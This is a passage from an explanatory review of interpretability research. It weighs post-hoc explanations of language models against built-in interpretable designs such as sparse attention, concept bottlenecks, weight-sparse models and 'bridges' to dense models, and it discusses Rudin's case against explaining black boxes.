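Oskin concludes that the modified models perform about as well as the ordinary one. That is fair when half of the attention heads are modified, but modifying all of them raised perplexity by about a third. Each result comes from a single training run of a 125-million-parameter model, so small differences could be due to chance.

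Selectivity is also a statistical property, so a selective entry may not have a clear meaning. When Oskin examined selective entries in a middle layer, about half had a clear interpretation, such as abstract concepts or groups of people. If the same proportion held in every layer, between a fifth and a third of all entries would be interpretable.

Combining these heads with MLPs built from similar logical operations produced a model that continues "it was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". Oskin traces the word to a unit that combines a superlative detector with a negation detector. The ordinary model's prediction can be explained in much the same way, since its MLPs contain one unit for superlatives and another for negative words. The new design's advantage is that its attention values are readable, although many of those in the early layers became constant in the combined model.

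### Other designs

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys a much wider range of designs and sorts them into five families. The first uses only operations that people can inspect. For example, GA²M adds up a constant, a learned function of each input and a learned function of each chosen pair, so every joint effect it models involves only two inputs and has its own term. In the second, concept bottlenecks make a model predict named concepts first and base its answer on them. Some bottlenecks also let information bypass the concepts, which improves performance but means that the concepts no longer account for the whole answer. The third separates different kinds of information inside the model's vectors. Backpack language models, for example, give each word several fixed sense vectors, and the context determines only their weights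 in a sum. The survey notes that this may be too restrictive where senses combine in more complicated ways. The fourth divides a model into specialised modules, and the fifth, which includes weight-sparse training, encourages sparse structure to develop by itself.

### Two different aims

A post-hoc study succeeds if it describes an existing model correctly, even if that model turns out to be hard to read. For example, Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in BERT's middle layers goes to the separator token, SEP. A built-in design changes the model, and it succeeds if the parts are readable and performance remains acceptable. A model that sends most of its attention to a separator would fail this standard, however accurately someone described it. But even a perfectly readable new model would not explain anything about BERT.

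Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for the second aim. She objects to using an opaque model to decide on bail or medical treatment and then training a second model to explain it. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because an explanation that always matched the original model would be equal to it, making the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't tell in which cases.

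An explanation could match every one of a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model works. For example, if a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race, an explanation that uses race might match most of its predictions even though the model doesn't use race. Rudin makes a similar complaint about attention maps for images. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly identical on the same photograph, because they show which part of the image a network attends to but not what it does with that part.

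She also rejects the assumption that readable models must be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict rearrest, uses more than 130 factors, yet three simple rules based on age and past crimes are about as accurate. Her evidence comes mostly from tabular data with meaningful features, and the pattern has not held for language models so far. Some of Oskin's designs carry only a small penalty in small models, but weight-sparse models need at least 100 times the usual compute.

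Rudin's central argument works best against explanations that are themselves approximate models, such as cross-layer transcoders. It is weaker against methods such as path patching, which run the original model. An explanation can also be incomplete without being wrong. For example, certain heads in GPT-2 small do attend to "Mary" and copy it, although that description could not replace the model. But Rudin is right that an explanation that matches the model completely does not simplify it. A full list of Möbius coefficients, for instance, matches every masked output but is as long as the list of outputs.

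### Replies to the case for built-in models

The most practical reply is that people already use opaque models. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that readable algorithms can't adequately model many real problems, and cites the view that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best average outcomes, even if it is opaque. Developers of large language models currently have little choice, since Gao and colleagues themselves consider it infeasible to train the most capable models with sparse weights. Existing models may also be more readable than researchers had assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that, in ordinary language models trained without any sparsity constraint, a computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features.

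Another reply is that readable parts can add up to an unreadable whole. *No silver bullet* points out that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and argues that even simple models, such as decision trees, need explaining. Rudin recommends sparse models partly because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. The circuit for closing a string already exceeds that, with 12 nodes. The nodes in the bracket circuit, including those left out of the description, have about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people will need automated tools to understand them, and acknowledge that some behaviour may have no simple description.

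A constraint also may not produce the meaning its designer intended. Gao, Meng and colleagues point out in their survey that sparsity does not guarantee clear meaning, because a sparse feature can still represent several unrelated things. About half of Oskin's selective entries had no clear interpretation, and some nodes in the weight-sparse circuits also take part in other tasks.

Some advocates of built-in explanations want them in only parts of a model. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues that post-hoc tools come too late for systems that act in the world and can't correct them reliably. But he also argues that making a whole language model readable would reduce its capacity too much. A vector with $d$ entries has room for far more than $d$ nearly perpendicular directions, and models use them to store more concepts than they have entries.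 Allowing only one concept per entry would limit them to $d$. Yang proposes readable checkpoints at several points in the computation, with ordinary networks between them. Most existing systems of this type handle only narrow tasks, and he acknowledges that nobody has a set of symbols broad enough for a general language model.

### Attention as a test case

The survey requires a built-in explanation to be causally necessary, meaning that the model must use the readable parts to compute its output, so changing them changes the output. Attention weights in a Transformer meet this requirement, since shuffling them ruins performance. But researchers have disputed for years whether these weights explain predictions, so being part of the computation is not enough to make something an explanation.

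The newer designs remove some of the reasons for doubting attention weights. With Draye and colleagues' gates, a head no longer has to attend to something when it has nothing to contribute. Oskin's bounded values give every value the same scale, which helps with the problem of large weights on short value vectors. But $W_O$ is unconstrained, so a value of 1 may still have a large or small effect.

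Neither design prevents positions from mixing content from many tokens. Having fewer open links should make the sources of that content easier to trace, but a position still can't be treated as just the word that appears there. Weight-sparse training doesn't prevent mixing either, since the induction-like circuit for "current" works only because one position stores the name of another token.

### Where the two approaches meet

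Draye and colleagues' sparse GPT-2 could serve as a new model, which only has to be readable and predict well, or as an explanation of the original GPT-2, which also has to work in the same way as the original. The evidence that it does is limited, because the additional training term compares only outputs, and networks with identical outputs can differ internally. For example, the sparse model copies letters with 9 heads. The other 52 heads in the original circuit may have been redundant, or the model may have learned a different method during the further training. Researchers would have to test the 9 heads in the original model to find out which.

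Gao and colleagues made the connection to an existing model explicit with "bridges". They train a sparse model next to a finished dense one with the same number of layers. Before every attention layer and MLP, an encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder translates them back. Besides the usual prediction loss, the training has three goals:

- The translated activations should match the real ones, in both directions.
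- If the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model finishes from the translated activations, the output should match the dense model's.
- The same should hold if the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose features are the activations of another working model. Unlike ordinary autoencoder features, these come with a readable network that computes some features from others.

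Gao and colleagues used the bridges to change a four-layer dense model. In its sparse partner, they found an entry that records whether a string began with a single or a double quote. They gave the models a double-quoted string, changed the entry to its value for a single quote, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. The effect was weaker when they changed an entry that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon.

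This is better evidence than matching outputs, because the sparse model correctly predicted the effect of a change inside the dense one. It shows that the dense model uses the information about the quote, but not that the dense model moves this information through the same kind of head. The training also tests only runs that switch between the models once, out of the $2^L$ ways to mix $L$ layers, and Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

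Built-in designs can also help test post-hoc tools. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and used it to predict where the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss. Guessing would give 50%.

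Each MLP's output is a sum of eight known vectors, so Korznikov and colleagues could check whether other methods recover them. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of one MLP, and a transcoder to predict the same MLP's outputs from its inputs. The transcoder's vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, and the autoencoder's had 0.47. Neither method recovered the vectors exactly, even though the researchers had given both the correct number of neurons and the correct number active at a time. The model's attention layers are ordinary, so the model doesn't provide known correct answers for interactions between tokens.
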